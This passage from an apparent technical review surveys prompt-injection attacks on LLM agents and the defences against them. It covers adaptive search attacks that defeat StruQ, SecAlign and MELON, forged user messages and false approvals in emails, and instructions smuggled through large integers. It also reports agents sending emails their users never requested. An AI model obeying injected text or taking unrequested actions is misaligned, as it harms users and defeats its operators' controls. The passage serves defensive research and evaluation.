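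They conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, because training constrains the model only on the encodings it includes. This shows that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other encodings. But the proof's last step goes from "the outputs are not guaranteed to match" to "the outputs don't match", which doesn't follow. A calculator that passes a million test sums may well get the rest right, even though the tests don't prove it, and an engineer might be able to prove it from the circuit.

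The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every planted command, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the equation. The paper therefore needs a further argument for its corollary that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible. In the researchers' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful requests under all five injection techniques. The injections changed the wording of the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that this isn't a change in a control output.

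### Can the exempt designs still answer questions?

The theorem doesn't apply to designs that use separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, typed attention, hard segment masks, or a policy engine outside the model to make control decisions. This doesn't prove that those designs are secure, so each still needs its own security argument.

A masked model can answer questions about a web page if the mask protects only some of its outputs, as with the email to Maria. Ordinary text isn't a control output under the paper's definition, so the mask doesn't need to cover a summary of the page. Refusals are harder to protect, because a chat model usually refuses in words, at the same positions where it would otherwise answer. Hiding the page from those positions would also prevent the model from summarizing it.

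With separate encoders, whether the boundary holds depends on how much information can pass between them. If the encoder that reads the page can pass on only a day of the week, an attacker can make it report the wrong day but can't send a command. However, the model can then answer only questions about days. If the encoder can pass on a summary, an attacker can use the summary to send an instruction. An outside policy engine lets the model read everything and answer freely, but it controls only the model's subsequent actions.

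Pant and colleagues also count ASIDE as an early example of the separation they want. That seems too generous, because the premises about attention and finite training still hold for ASIDE. The answer's tokens still attend to the rotated text, and training covers only some of the possible wordings.

### A theorem about separation from content alone

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) consider a system that puts trusted and untrusted text in one token stream. The system identifies commands using only the tokens and the model's internal computation, without a source label verified by a trusted component. Their theorem is that some attacker-controlled text has a non-zero probability of making the model treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction.

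The theorem's proof is only a sketch. The argument is that any separation learned from content is a heuristic, and that an attacker who controls the content can find text that crosses its boundary. This is plausible as a prediction, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. A model might, for instance, learn to take commands only from the first 70 positions. An attacker who writes everything after those positions can't move text into them, and so can't cross that boundary. Training may never produce exactly that rule, but the theorem is supposed to cover every learned rule.

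"Non-zero probability" is also a weak conclusion, because a model that samples from an ordinary softmax gives every sequence of tokens some probability, including a harmful tool call that no attacker requested. An operator needs to know whether that probability is one in ten or one in a trillion.

Bhattarai and Vu also make a narrower claim, that training alone may reduce attacks but can't provide a deterministic guarantee. This is much easier to accept, and it doesn't require their theorem, since success on a finite set of examples doesn't guarantee success on others.

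A scheme that labels every token by source falls outside the theorem's conditions. But the accompanying definition of command–data separation requires both that nobody can forge a label and that text labelled as data can never trigger an operation reserved for commands. A complete hard mask can meet the second requirement for the outputs it protects. ISE, AIR, ASIDE and finite attention gates have reliable labels but can't guarantee the second requirement, so a buyer has to rely on attack tests.

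### How trained defences fared against adaptive attacks

Two well-known trained defences show how much the choice of attack matters. StruQ ("structured queries") separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens, removes those tokens from incoming data, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data field. SecAlign combines the same separation with the preference training described earlier.

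Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked both defences and ten others against injections or jailbreaks. Each automated attack generates candidate texts, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising candidates to improve the next round. Depending on the defence, they ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests changes.

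AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against Meta's version of SecAlign, but the search attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Against the sandwich defence, the success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to more than 95 per cent with search. Reinforcement learning attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call again. The search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew fully how it worked.

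More than 500 participants in an online competition collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search attack broke 69 per cent of them. Pooling their efforts gave the participants an advantage over a single automated method, but a real product may also face many attackers. Nasr and colleagues caution against using their figures to rank defences, since they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

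*May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes an attack that uses the model's weights and is designed around its attention mechanism. Its success rates reached 85 to 95 per cent against StruQ, SecAlign and the later SecAlign++ on prompts that the attack had not been optimised for.

Neither study tested a scheme that masks or gates attention, so the rates don't carry over directly. But a finite gate still relies on the rest of the model to ignore whatever gets through, and Shilov and colleagues eventually broke their own gate with a white-box attack. SecAlign's 2 per cent figure did not hold up, which is a good reason to give little weight to similar figures from fixed attacks.

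### Competitions and newer models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a larger competition against 13 models, most of them frontier models from late 2025. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user in its final response. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, including SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

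The success rate per attempt can mislead in either direction. If each attempt on Opus had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been independent, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Operators therefore need to know both how often attacks succeed and which tasks they break.

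The results also depend on which model the attacks came from. Attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones would therefore make it look almost invulnerable.

The setting favoured the attackers in some ways, since they could read the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But each had only one injection point and one turn, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off. The organisers have repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a public bug bounty against production agents.

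Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none in 40 attempts to reproduce well-known attacks. The true success rate for the multi-step attacks could still be about 2 per cent. A model with Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent would have about an even chance of resisting all 140.

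Attackers have also improved. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, its attacks had a higher average success rate than the human participants'. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and notes that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### When the attacker supplies a false fact

Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), in which a second copy of the model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a task such as a summary. The emails falsely suggested that the user had already authorised a reply, but contained no commands to the assistant. The attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs. The assistant sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7 per cent of the 150 scenarios,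 compared with 0.67 per cent for unoptimised emails. The optimised emails worked 63.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 without further changes.

The researchers argue that separating instructions from data misses attacks that mislead an agent without giving it an order. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should issue the refund depends on whether that statement is true, and an agent that ignored such statements would also block genuine approvals. The researchers draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the appropriateness of an information flow depends on its sender, receiver, subject, type of information and conditions. An attacker can misrepresent any of these.

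Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, the sender invented the approval. If the agent pays with probability p, it makes the wrong decision with probability p when the approval is false and 1 − p when it is real, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays 10 per cent of the time resists 90 per cent of these attacks but also rejects 90 per cent of the genuine claims.

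The proof is valid, but it applies to any decision-maker, including a human clerk. It also applies only when the two situations are indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such pairs exist in every deployment. If the agent can check the approval in a trusted expense system, the two cases no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each check covers only some of them. So "always" is a prediction about future agents with many loosely defined tasks, which the theorem alone doesn't establish.

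The experiment also left out some obvious checks. The assistant's instructions told it not to ask the user before sending. Many of the successful emails included a forged message from the user, and a trust label would have shown that it came from the email. The model might still have believed the message, but a program could have compared the label with the permission required. Labels help less with the refund, because true and false statements from the same sender have the same label.

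Training a model to ignore injections can make this kind of judgment worse. In a test where the user had asked only for a read-only task, Llama-3.3-70B sent an email in 54.0 per cent of cases when the incoming message claimed authority and 49.8 per cent when it didn't. The version trained with SecAlign sent one in 88.2 per cent of cases with the claim and 85.1 per cent without it. The false claim raised each rate by only three to four percentage points, which suggests that the main failure was a tendency to take actions the user hadn't requested.

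### What a credible evaluation must include

Testers should attack with full knowledge of the defence. For an attention scheme, they should know how the application assigns labels, what the mask or gate does and, for an open model, the weights. They should also run the same attack with the restriction switched off. If the attack fails then too, a low success rate with the restriction on may only reflect a weak attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two methods for training attackers by reinforcement learning never found a successful attack on frontier models.

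A test report should state how much effort went into the attack. The original GCG uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token string. Kariyappa and Suh's tests of AIR ran it for only 50 or 200 steps. *Render Before Reading* (2026) is a useful example of how to disclose the effort of human testers. It reports that seven experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. A bank could compare that budget with what a thief might be willing to spend.

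The scoring of attacks also needs checking. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of older and newer models, reports that attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs according to a judge model, but 15.4 per cent according to fixed rules. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, because an attack can cause the judge to record a success when the target was not compromised.

The attacker's text should enter through every level that an outsider can reach, including levels it reaches only after something else has copied it.

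| Where the attacker's text enters | What the test should establish |
|---|---|
| Web page or tool output | Whether protected outputs change at all, and whether the answer obeys the page |
| Material pasted into the user's message | Whether the application labels it separately from the request |
| The model's own summary of a page | Whether later positions trust what the summary repeats |
| A message to a subagent, or a saved task | Whether the text keeps its original level |
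| The user's own request | Whether the operator's rules still hold |

A hard mask fails if any protected output changes, even if the new output looks harmless. With a gate or a learned mark, testers have to count harmful actions and measure how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

Finally, the test has to run for several turns to catch laundering through summaries and cached keys and values. Earlier turns can also change how the agent judges a request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a history of legitimate requests can help an agent recognise an improper one. Such a history cut the share of out-of-scope requests that Sonnet 4.6 carried out from 29.9 to 7.0 per cent, but GPT-5.4's share fell only from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent. They warn that an attacker who takes part in the early turns could use that history to make a later request look normal. An evaluation should therefore include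 some conversations in which the attacker behaves well for several turns before asking for anything harmful.

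## Enforcing trust levels outside the model

The main alternative to restricting attention is to let the model read everything and restrict what its output can do. The application labels each piece of text, works out a label for the model's output, and uses ordinary code to allow or block each tool call. This needs no change to the model. Each decision depends on the labels and not on the wording, so an attacker can't change it with persuasive text. Pant and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply to such designs.

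### Emailing the summary

Suppose the user in the web-page example asks the assistant to summarise the page and email the summary to Maria. The page still contains an instruction to add a link to the attacker's site, and now also contains one to send the email to the attacker's address.

Costa and colleagues label data separately for integrity and confidentiality. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. These four combinations form a product lattice, in which data may flow from one combination to another only if both labels permit it. Trusted public data can go anywhere, while untrusted secret data can go only to places that accept untrusted, secret data. A finer version replaces "public" and "secret" with the set of people who may read the data.

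The simplest labelled agent handles the request like this:

1. The application labels the system prompt and the request trusted and public.
2. The model asks for the page. It has read only trusted text, so the call is trusted and the application runs it.
3. The application adds the page to the history and labels it untrusted and public. The history as a whole is now untrusted.
4. The model writes a call to the email tool, with an address and a summary. The whole call is untrusted because the model had read the page.
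5. Before running the call, the application checks the labels against a policy.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the call is trusted, so it would block this email to either Maria or the attacker, even if the page were harmless. The second allows a message if every recipient may read its contents. Anyone may read a public page, so this policy would allow the email to either address. It limits what an attacker can steal but doesn't prevent the attacker from directing the agent's actions.

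Kolluri and colleagues allow a call to a data-sending tool if it passes either check. The attacker could then receive a summary of a public page, but not one that drew on the user's private email. The user wanted to email only Maria, and none of these rules achieves that.

### Keeping the page from the planner

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model, the planner, chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. The application stores untrusted text in variables, and the planner refers to them by name:

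1. The planner fetches the page. The application stores the text as PAGE and tells the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of PAGE. The quarantined model writes one, and the application stores it as SUMMARY.
3. The planner calls the email tool with Maria's address and SUMMARY as the body.
4. The application checks that the decision to send and the address both came from a trusted context, then inserts the summary and sends the email.

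The page can't change the address, because the planner reads the same text whatever the page contains. This is noninterference for the address, provided the page can't affect anything else the planner reads, such as an error message. But the quarantined model may still obey the other instruction and put the attacker's link in the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Requiring a trusted body would prevent this, but would also block every summary of untrusted text.

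CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the planner write its plan as code. The application tracks each value's permissions and checks them before each tool call. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what tools return, so the agent couldn't, for instance, carry out a to-do list it finds in an email. Kolluri and colleagues cite two sources for the loss of up to 30 per cent mentioned earlier, CaMeL and Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES.

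FIDES hides a tool result only if reading it would make the planner's label more restrictive. If an email has a trusted date and an untrusted body, the planner can read the date but gets only a variable name for the body. The planner can also open the variable, but its history then takes on the untrusted label, and the policy may block later actions.

This kind of label tracking has a weaker formal guarantee than noninterference. Costa and colleagues show that it can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that for any sequence of tool calls, secret data can't flow directly to a place outsiders can observe. Outsiders may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. If an agent reads a private diary and then looks up the weather in Lisbon, the lookup may reveal something about the diary. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads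 a secret.

The next table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the whole history, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

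FIDES with policy checks completes 50 per cent of tasks, averaged over the four areas. Costa and colleagues emphasise that this is 8 points more than the agent with a single label. It is also 34 points less than the undefended agent. About 24 of those 34 points are lost even with the checks off, apparently because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's score in the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent, so newer models would probably lose less.

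Hiding text can also lead an agent to guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged a large payment suspicious without reading its description and changed the password, which the benchmark scored as a success.

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent, 21 times against FIDES with the checks off, and never with the checks on. The researchers had labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company wouldn't have a list of the attacks it will face, so it would have to label more fields untrusted, which would block more legitimate tasks, or risk trusting a field that an attacker can write to.

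### Passing a number instead of a sentence

Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the page. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email Maria only if the museum's website says it is open on Friday. Software can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "true" or "false". FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false value while rejecting untrusted text. An attacker who controls the page can still decide whether Maria gets the email, but can't send the planner a new instruction in a single bit.

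Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents around it in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model can pass the planner only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended → typed | Attack success, undefended → typed |
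|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 → 22.4% | 31.7 → 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.0% | 63.0 → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 → 45.0% | 98.9 → 0% |

The shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The scheduling agent reduces an email to a list of time slots. These tasks suit the method because a few values contain most of what the planner needs. A bug report is harder to compress. The quarantined model passes on a category of bug, the expected size of the fix and a list of places in the code, but the planner never reads the user's explanation of what went wrong, which probably accounts for most of the 23-point loss.

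A 100-digit integer can encode about 41 characters of text, enough for a short instruction if the planner happened to decode it. Jacob and colleagues' argument that an integer can't represent a command therefore holds only for small enough integers. They limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of attack, and a developer should also limit the range of each number, as the shopping agent does.

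Jacob and colleagues say their method also doesn't prevent an attacker from sending false values. The shopping agent limits the damage by using the median score. If four honest reviews score 7, 8, 8 and 9 and an attacker's review scores 0, the median is still 8. An attacker who wrote three of the five reviews would control the median. The bug-fixing agent has no such protection, so a false report could direct it to working code, perhaps a security check that the attacker wants changed.

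### Asking the user less often

An agent whose action is blocked can ask the user for permission. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to reduce these requests. FIDES's planner isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable and only later find that this has blocked the email it was going to send. Prudentia gives the planner its current label and shows which tools require trusted input. Before opening a variable, the planner has to give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

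If the planner does need the text, it can ask the user to endorse it, which raises the text's label to trusted. It can also read the text without endorsement and ask for approval if it later needs to take a restricted action. Endorsement requires fewer requests when many actions will follow, as with the ten-item to-do list. If the agent only has to answer a question, reading without endorsement avoids a request. The planner chooses between these options, but the labels determine whether an action needs approval, so an injection can't persuade the agent to skip approval.

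The next table gives the results for o3-mini on AgentDojo. The last column counts the approvals needed across all the tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| One label for the whole history | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

On o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2 per cent compared with 75.7). Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, because the tasks there are to upvote a post or comment on it, which the agent can do without reading untrusted text.

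These figures assume that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. Kolluri and colleagues point out that people who get frequent requests start to approve them without much thought, so fewer requests should help. But the number of requests doesn't reflect how hard each one is to check, and checking a long email for a hidden instruction takes more care than checking one address. The experiments didn't measure how often people would miss a hidden instruction.

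### What Composable Trust proves and what it measures

In *Composable Trust*, Shkolnikov separates the choice of action from the quality of the text. A small program, the monitor, ranks inputs as SYSTEM, USER, CONTENT or WEB. It takes the operation from the highest-ranked source present and runs an outside action only if the inputs controlling that action rank high enough. Lower-ranked text can supply material for an answer but cannot affect whether the action runs. In the web-page example, the monitor would need a rule that lets a user's request trigger an email. The page could then affect the email's body, but not the decision to send it.

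Shkolnikov proves this by checking all 8,729 configurations of labels up to a certain number of inputs. A low-ranked input could not change the operation or authorise an action in any of them. The proof extends to any number of inputs because combining labels can only lower the result. It assumes correct labels and an uncompromised monitor but nothing about the model, so it would hold even for a model that obeyed every injection. The monitor would give no protection if the software promoted an attacker's text to a user message, as in He and colleagues' experiments.

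The proof doesn't cover the wording of the answer, so Shkolnikov added and measured two defences for it. In the first, passivation, the model rewrites each lower-ranked input as plain facts without commands. The second, the wrapper, marks each input with its rank and an unpredictable tag and instructs the model to obey only the SYSTEM text. With four ranks, a request takes four model calls.

On new examples, an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model resisted 27 per cent of injections without these defences and 94 per cent with them. A judge model classified each output by whether it had followed the injection. Searching for the attacker's chosen word instead gave lower resistance rates of 25 and 85 per cent, partly because it counted answers that quoted the word while refusing as failures. In one failure, the SYSTEM text contained a request for a summary of the relationship between two characters,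 but the model followed an injected instruction and wrote a haiku.

The reported quality loss of about 4 per cent comes from 30 harmless tasks. The model completed 77 per cent of them without the defences and 73 per cent with them, a difference of one task, so the true loss could be zero or several times larger. All of these tests were requests for text, so they don't show how many multi-step tasks an agent could complete under the monitor.

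Shkolnikov also had a second Gemma model develop attacks against the defence, with ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios. The defence held in 87 per cent of the scenarios (95 per cent confidence interval 70 to 95), and none of the attacks triggered an unauthorised action. The test was much smaller than the searches Nasr and colleagues used against StruQ and SecAlign, and Shkolnikov describes a defence that its own author couldn't break as "only a floor".

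### Which words came from the page?

After a model has read a page, the application can't easily tell which parts of its output the page affected, so it has to apply every input's label to everything the model writes. This leads to the low-water-mark dilemma described earlier. Two-model designs avoid this for the planner by keeping the page out of its input, but the quarantined model still has the problem. If that model copies Maria's address from the user's request into the summary, the copy gets the page's label.

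Several researchers have tried to trace influence more precisely. Siddiqui and colleagues regenerate the response, while RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, uses attention weights or a judge model to decide which labels to keep. Attention weights can miss text that affected the output indirectly, through other positions.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, instead measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The measure is based on how much the probabilities of the next word would change if a little random noise were added to the embeddings of a chosen span, such as one sentence of the page. The larger the change, the more information flows from that span.

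The ideal measure is the mutual information between the noise and the next word, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers use an approximation:

GIF = ½ log₂ det(I + τM)

τ is the variance of the noise, I is the identity matrix, and M measures how strongly the next word's probabilities respond to noise in each direction. If only one direction matters and τ times the sensitivity in that direction is 3, the flow is ½ log₂(1 + 3), or 1 bit. In the researchers' example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. An estimated 82 bits flow from that instruction into the recommendation, compared with 27 from the system prompt's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the context.

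Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF doesn't underestimate the true flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks towards zero. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. But the result covers only tiny changes to the existing text, and an attacker can replace whole sentences. Noninterference covers those replacements too, because it applies to every possible page.

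A very effective injection could also have a low score. When the model is choosing between two words with probabilities p and 1 − p, the sensitivities in M are proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the words are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9 per cent. If an injection makes the model almost certain to write the attacker's address, a little noise hardly changes the output, and the measured flow is close to zero. A policy that blocked calls above a fixed number of bits could then miss the attack. The researchers rank the spans in their tests, which largely avoids this problem because the same factor reduces all the scores.

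On three benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows. But a high score isn't enough reason to block text, since a good summary also depends heavily on the page it summarizes. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the highest-scoring text to a small judge model. This combination matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 judging alone, at up to 81 times lower token cost. However, the decision then depends on a model that reads the attacker's text, which the other designs in this section avoid.

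Scores from a small open model also worked for models up to 200 times larger, so an application could use GIF without access to the deployed model's weights. But the proof applies only to the model that produced the scores, so it wouldn't cover the deployed model.

### Comparing the two places to enforce a boundary

| Approach | What it guarantees | What it costs in capability | Needs the model's weights | Prevents a misleading answer |
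|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hard mask | the page can't affect the protected outputs | those outputs can't use the page | yes | only if the answer can't read the page |
| Learned marks and gates | nothing | varies with the model and the strictness | yes | often, if the page gives an order |
| One model with labels and policy checks | untrusted calls can't take restricted actions | many actions after reading a page | no | no |
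| Two models | the page can't choose the action or its trusted parameters | plans that depend on the page | no | no |
| Two models with typed values | the page reaches the planner only as a few limited values | whatever those values leave out | no | no |

A hard mask and a two-model design can protect Maria's address equally well. For most developers the two-model design is easier, because it works with models available only through a company's API and avoids the problems with caches, recurrent layers and expert limits that can break a mask. A mask might save computation by letting one model use the same context for both the address and the summary.

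No experiment has compared gates with outside checks on the same model and tasks. Without an attack, Shilov and colleagues' gated Llama completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks than the original model, while FIDES lost 34 points on GPT-4o. But the gates provide no guarantee, and the models differ. Both approaches have trouble when the agent should follow instructions in untrusted text. The gates nearly halved Llama's completion rate on AgentDyn, and an agent with outside checks would have to ask the user for endorsement or approval.

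Outside checks do little to stop answers that mislead the reader without triggering a forbidden action. With policy checks on, 14 attacks still succeeded by AgentDojo's criteria against a simpler version of FIDES that never opens variables. Costa and colleagues excluded all 14. One of their reasons for excluding such cases was that some attacks only changed text. Excluding text-only attacks is reasonable in a test of whether attackers can control tools, but a user who books a hotel because an attacker planted a recommendation has still been misled.

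In the web-page example, Maria would receive the attacker's link in an email that passed every check. Ordinary code could remove links from untrusted text, but it can't remove a false sentence so easily. One of Costa and colleagues' policies for Slack allows an untrusted message only if it contains no web address. A gate or a learned mark might stop the quarantined model from obeying the instruction to add the link, so a developer with access to the weights could use one in that model and keep the checks outside it. The summary would still need the page's label, because a finite gate lets some of the page's influence through.
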